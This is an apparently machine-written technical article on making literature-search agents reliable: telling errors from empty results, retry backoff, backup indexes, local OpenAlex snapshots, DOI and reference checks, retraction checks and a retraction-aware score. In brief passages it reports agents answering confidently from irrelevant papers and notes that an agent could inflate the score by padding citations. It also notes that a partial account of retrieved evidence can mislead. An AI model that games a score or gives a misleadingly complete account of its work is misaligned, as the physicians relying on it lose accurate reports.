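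Searching several databases in parallel avoids this. *Distribird* (2026), which looks up published values for use in scientific models, searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex at the same time. *TechRAG* (2026), a system for technical literature, can query Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar on every attempt and merge the results. TechRAG stops once a model has approved two relevant papers, which is too few for a physician who wants every trial.

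Comparing the lists is a better test. If OpenAlex returns nine trials that PubMed did not, the agent can search PubMed for those nine by their PubMed IDs. If PubMed finds them, the first query was too narrow. If it doesn't, PubMed's index may be incomplete, and the agent should rely on OpenAlex for now. The agent would still miss any paper absent from both indexes.

### Telling an error from an empty result

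The code that calls an index should pass the model one of three outcomes: papers, no matches or a failed search. Status codes distinguish most cases. OpenAlex's *Error Handling* lists 200 for success, 404 for a record that does not exist, 429 for a user who has sent too many requests or spent the day's budget, and 500 for a temporary server fault. Only a 200 with an empty list means that the search found nothing. OpenAlex also returns 404 for a private collection that the user has no permission to read.

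A publisher's site may return a success code but send a login page instead of the PDF the agent requested. The software in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) checks that each download begins with the characters that mark a PDF and looks for an access-denied page inside it. If a file fails either check, the software tries the next of up to four sources.

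An agent's own filters can also produce an empty list. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which searches Europe PMC on behalf of other agents, rejects malformed queries before sending them. If its relevance filters reject every paper, it returns the unfiltered list. This guards against an overly strict filter, but when nobody has studied the question, the model receives only irrelevant papers. Some agents in DeepStress answered confidently from irrelevant papers, so the list should at least carry a note that the filters rejected every paper on it.

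When an agent retrieves a long list, it should also compare the number of records it received with the stated total. Crossref's *Tips and tricks* advises programs to stop when a page contains fewer records than requested, but this rule would not have caught the cursor fault of July 2026. Splitting a large query by day or week makes a missing part easier to find and fetch again.

### Retrying a failed call

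A program that retries immediately adds load to a service that may already have too much. The usual remedy is to double the wait after each failure, up to a limit. Google's *Error handling, rate limiting, and quota management*, written partly for developers of AI agents, gives the rule as:

delay = min(longest delay, first delay × 2ⁿ)

Here n counts the earlier attempts, starting from zero. With a first delay of one second, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Google also recommends jitter, a small random change to each wait. Without it, thousands of agents that failed at the same moment would all retry together.

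Some errors do not justify a retry. A 400 error means the query itself is wrong. A 429 from OpenAlex may mean the day's budget is gone, in which case waiting 16 seconds won't help. OpenAlex's sample code retries every 429 the same way, so an agent should check the remaining budget in the response before retrying.

Retries can also take a long time. The sample code allows 30 seconds for each of five attempts, plus a total of 15 seconds of waiting between them. If a server never replies, one lookup takes 165 seconds, and thirty lookups in a row take over 80 minutes. The agent should therefore have a circuit breaker, a rule that stops calls to a service after a few consecutive failures and tests it with a single request some minutes later.

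### What a backup adds

Retries help with faults that last seconds, but doi.org's March 2026 outage lasted three hours. For longer outages the agent needs a second service, which helps less if the two tend to fail at the same time.

If two services are each up 99 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, of the time. If both also rely on one upstream service that is up 99 percent of the time, the agent can reach at least one of them 0.99 × 0.9999, or 98.99 percent, of the time. Adding more backups that rely on the same upstream service cannot raise this above 99 percent.

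| Arrangement | Share of time with no service | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two independent services | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two services, with the second down during a fifth of the first's outages | 0.2% | 18 hours |
| Two services that need the same upstream service | 1.01% | 88 hours |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the second. Two services may both use Cloudflare, and when one fails, the agents that depended on it may all switch to the other and overload it.

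Two services may depend on the same upstream service for one task but not for another. OpenAlex can replace Crossref for searches, but it cannot receive new retractions from Crossref during a Crossref outage. All DOI links depend on doi.org.

These figures count only visible failures. A service that returns half a list counts as up.

### A local copy with a date

If both indexes stay down, the agent can search a copy of OpenAlex on its own server. OpenAlex releases its whole catalogue free every quarter, according to OpenAlex's *Snapshot*, and subscribers can download a new copy every day. The September 2026 release took up about 745 gigabytes compressed and several terabytes unpacked, so it suits a hospital or a company better than one physician's laptop.

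A local copy keeps working when the internet connection fails, but it goes out of date. At Crossref's growth of roughly 33,000 records a day, a quarterly copy would lack about 3 million recent records just before the next release.

An old copy would also lack recent retractions. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, from an open database of retracted papers, counts 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, or about 19 a day. At that rate, a three-month-old copy would lack about 1,700 notices.

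Copies also preserve old mistakes. Portenoy warned users that the roughly 2,300 works OpenAlex wrongly labelled as retracted may still have that label in the January and February 2024 snapshots. Updating a copy can cause new errors. Meyer (2026), in *Enterprise*, explains that when a record changes, OpenAlex files the new version under a new date and leaves the old version where it was. A program that reads the old version could treat a retracted paper as sound, so it should keep only the latest version of each record.

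Each OpenAlex snapshot includes a manifest, a file that lists the snapshot's contents and date. OpenAlex writes the manifest last, so its presence shows that the release is complete. The agent can also quote the snapshot's date to the physician.

Retraction data is much easier to keep current. The Retraction Watch Database is a free file that Retraction Watch updates every working day, according to Crossref. It lists DOIs and PubMed IDs where they exist, with the type of notice and the reasons for it. An agent that downloads this file each morning can still check references against it when every service is down. The file may well have been up to date during Crossref's fault of 29 May 2026, which delayed retractions in the API.

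### Looking up each DOI

Lange and colleagues guard against invented references by letting the manuscript-writing agent cite only papers the system has retrieved. An agent that takes references from web pages or other papers' bibliographies needs to check that the works exist.

Looking up the DOI is the simplest check, but it misses most false references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on a mix of real computer-science references and invented or altered ones. The table shows four of the results. The last column is calculated for a reference list in which 2 percent of entries are false.

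| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without lookups | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Fixed rules, then Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

A DOI lookup misses many false references because some have no DOI and others carry the DOI of a different, real paper. The agent should compare the reference's title and authors with the record that the DOI leads to. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that does this with Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and scores how closely the details match. *citecheck* (2026) is a prototype tool that agents can call to run similar checks.

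GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged nearly half of the real references because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one of the three databases had no match, and real papers are often missing from one. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details contradict a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. Their two-stage checker did much better, but they developed its rules alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper bound.

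A model's memory alone is a poor check for new papers. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76 percent of real references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41 percent of real references to older papers.

For links without DOIs, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) introduces urlhealth, a tool that requests each page and checks the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy. An archived copy shows that a dead link once worked.

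It is harder to automate checking whether a paper supports the claim that cites it. The same source reports that CiteGuard, a tool that matches passages to the papers they should cite, reached 68 percent accuracy on a test where people reached 70 percent.

### Checking retraction status before citing

Lawyers have long made a routine of checking a case's status before they cite it. In 1873, Frank Shepard began printing labels that listed later cases affecting an earlier one, including any that had overruled it, according to Tesseract Academy. Similarly, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses Retraction Watch data to flag retracted trials in its database and now also looks for reviews that rely on them, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

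A research agent can request a paper's record from Crossref and read the "updated-by" field, which lists notices about the paper. A similar field, "update-to", is in the notice's own record and points back to the paper. A program that looked for "update-to" in the paper's record would find nothing and might treat the paper as sound. An older experimental Crossref API also fails silently, because it still answers requests, but Crossref warns that its retraction data is out of date.

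The agent should also check a paper's title for signs of retraction. Inera's *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* explains that some publishers record a retraction at Crossref only by changing the title. Inera's reference checker, Edifix, therefore checks titles too.

One OpenAlex request can cover up to 100 DOIs, according to OpenAlex's *LLM quick reference*, so a list of thirty references needs only one call. OpenAlex and Crossref both use Retraction Watch data, so PubMed's retraction labels are a more independent second check for medical papers.

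When indexes disagree about whether a paper has been retracted, the agent should treat any flag as a reason to read the notice. Requiring two sources to agree would miss some retractions, and discarding every flagged paper would lose sound work. If the notice confirms the retraction, the agent should remove the paper and reconsider its conclusion. If the physician asked about that paper, the agent should put the warning in the text next to the title, since clear labels improved models' choices in Gracia's experiment.

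With about 19 notices a day across hundreds of millions of papers, a journal is very unlikely to retract one of the agent's sources while the agent is working. A final check is useful mainly because it also covers papers that didn't go through the earlier searches, such as a PDF from the physician or a record saved months ago. Crossref advises programs to save its records because most rarely change, but an agent should make a new request for the retraction status.

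### How often the check would matter

The share of papers that journals retract in a year passed 0.2 percent in 2022, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025). If 2 in every 1,000 papers are retracted and an agent draws 100 citations at random, the chance that it cites at least one retracted paper is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

Earlier studies of the whole literature found only 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, but rates vary greatly between publishers. Oppenlaender calculated 4 per 10,000 for Elsevier and 320 for Hindawi, which retracted thousands of papers at once.

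| Retracted papers per 10,000 | Chance of at least one in 30 citations | Chance of at least one in 100 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Elsevier) | 1% | 4% |
| 8 (top of the earlier range) | 2% | 8% |
| 20 (2 in 1,000) | 6% | 18% |
| 320 (Hindawi) | 62% | 96% |

An agent selects papers on one subject rather than at random, so the risk could differ from 18 percent. It could be higher if a single discredited author or paper mill has published many papers on that subject, or if the agent favours highly cited papers, some of which are famous retractions. On a subject with few retractions, the risk could be far lower.

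*Retraction data are still useless – almost* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, argues that retractions are negligible beside the 40 to 80 percent of unretracted work that may be unreliable. Those estimates vary widely, but the post is right that the lack of a retraction proves little about a paper's quality. Checking for retractions is still worthwhile because it takes one call and can remove a trial that a journal has already withdrawn.

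### A score for retracted citations

Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score for AI research systems in *Dead Science Walking*:

Rₐ = 1 − u / max(1, c)

Here u is the number of retracted papers that an answer cites as support without a warning, and c is the total number of citations that support its claims. Mentioning a retracted paper in a neutral account of its retraction carries no penalty. The "max" prevents division by zero when an answer has no citations.

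An answer with 200 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 1 − 1/200 = 0.995, whether the retracted paper supports a background remark or the whole conclusion. If the physician's answer rests on one retracted trial, that score is badly misleading. An agent can also raise its score by adding citations to sound papers, since the same retracted trial gives 0.9 among ten citations but 0.995 among 200.

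Chauhan recognises part of this problem. Retractions are rare, so a system that cites broadly may often score about 0.998 without checking anything. Chauhan therefore considers the score most informative on contested or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers are more common.

Weighting citations by importance would help. The score would then be 1 minus the retracted papers' share of the total weight. If the retracted trial carried 60 percent of the weight behind the conclusion, the answer would score 0.4. Analyses that pool trials already assign each one a weight, but most written answers have no such weights, so a person or a model would have to judge each citation's importance.

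Another option is to remove each retracted paper, run the analysis again and see whether the conclusion changes. This tests what the physician cares about, but it takes longer, and the second run may differ for other reasons. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four AI search tools over sixteen runs and found that repeated searches returned different sets of papers. A fair comparison would therefore keep the other sources fixed.

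Both scores depend on complete retraction data. If Crossref has no record of a paper's retraction notice, an answer that cites the paper can score a perfect 1.

### Telling the physician what is missing

In the last step, the agent tells the physician what failed and how that affects the results. It might write: "PubMed did not respond. These results come from OpenAlex and a local copy dated 14 October 2026. I could not check two of the 30 references for retractions." For the other 28, "no retraction notice in Crossref or PubMed today" is more accurate than "not retracted".

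*ResearchPilot* (2026), which drafts literature reviews, similarly continues with its other source and shows a warning when Semantic Scholar rejects its requests.

The agent should also report which evidence is missing, because it may differ from the rest. When Tesseract Academy measured how often OpenAlex labels retraction notices as retracted papers, its daily budget ran out after 107,200 of 134,094 records. The partial data gave a rate of 64 percent, but the full data gave 94.5 percent, because most of the remaining records were notices. Reporting only that 80 percent of the records had been retrieved would have been accurate but misleading.

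### What the checks cost

Normally, searching two indexes in parallel takes only as long as the slower one, and checking a local retraction file adds almost no delay. Outages cause longer delays, so the agent needs a limit on total waiting time as well as on each call.

Searching two indexes doubles the number of searches, and trying every failed call five times can multiply traffic fivefold just when a service is failing. If millions of agents did this, they could prolong the outage. Circuit breakers, saved results and batched DOI lookups reduce the load, and save money where an index charges for use.

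Wrongly rejecting sound papers may be the most serious error, because the physician cannot see it. An agent with the error rate of GPT-5.1 with lookups would reject about 14 of 30 real references, compared with one for the two-stage checker. An agent with an old copy of the retraction data would also keep rejecting papers that have since been reinstated. Oppenlaender found 98 reinstatements among ten publishers' notices. The agent should list every paper it rejects, with the reason, so that the physician can check for trials rejected by mistake.
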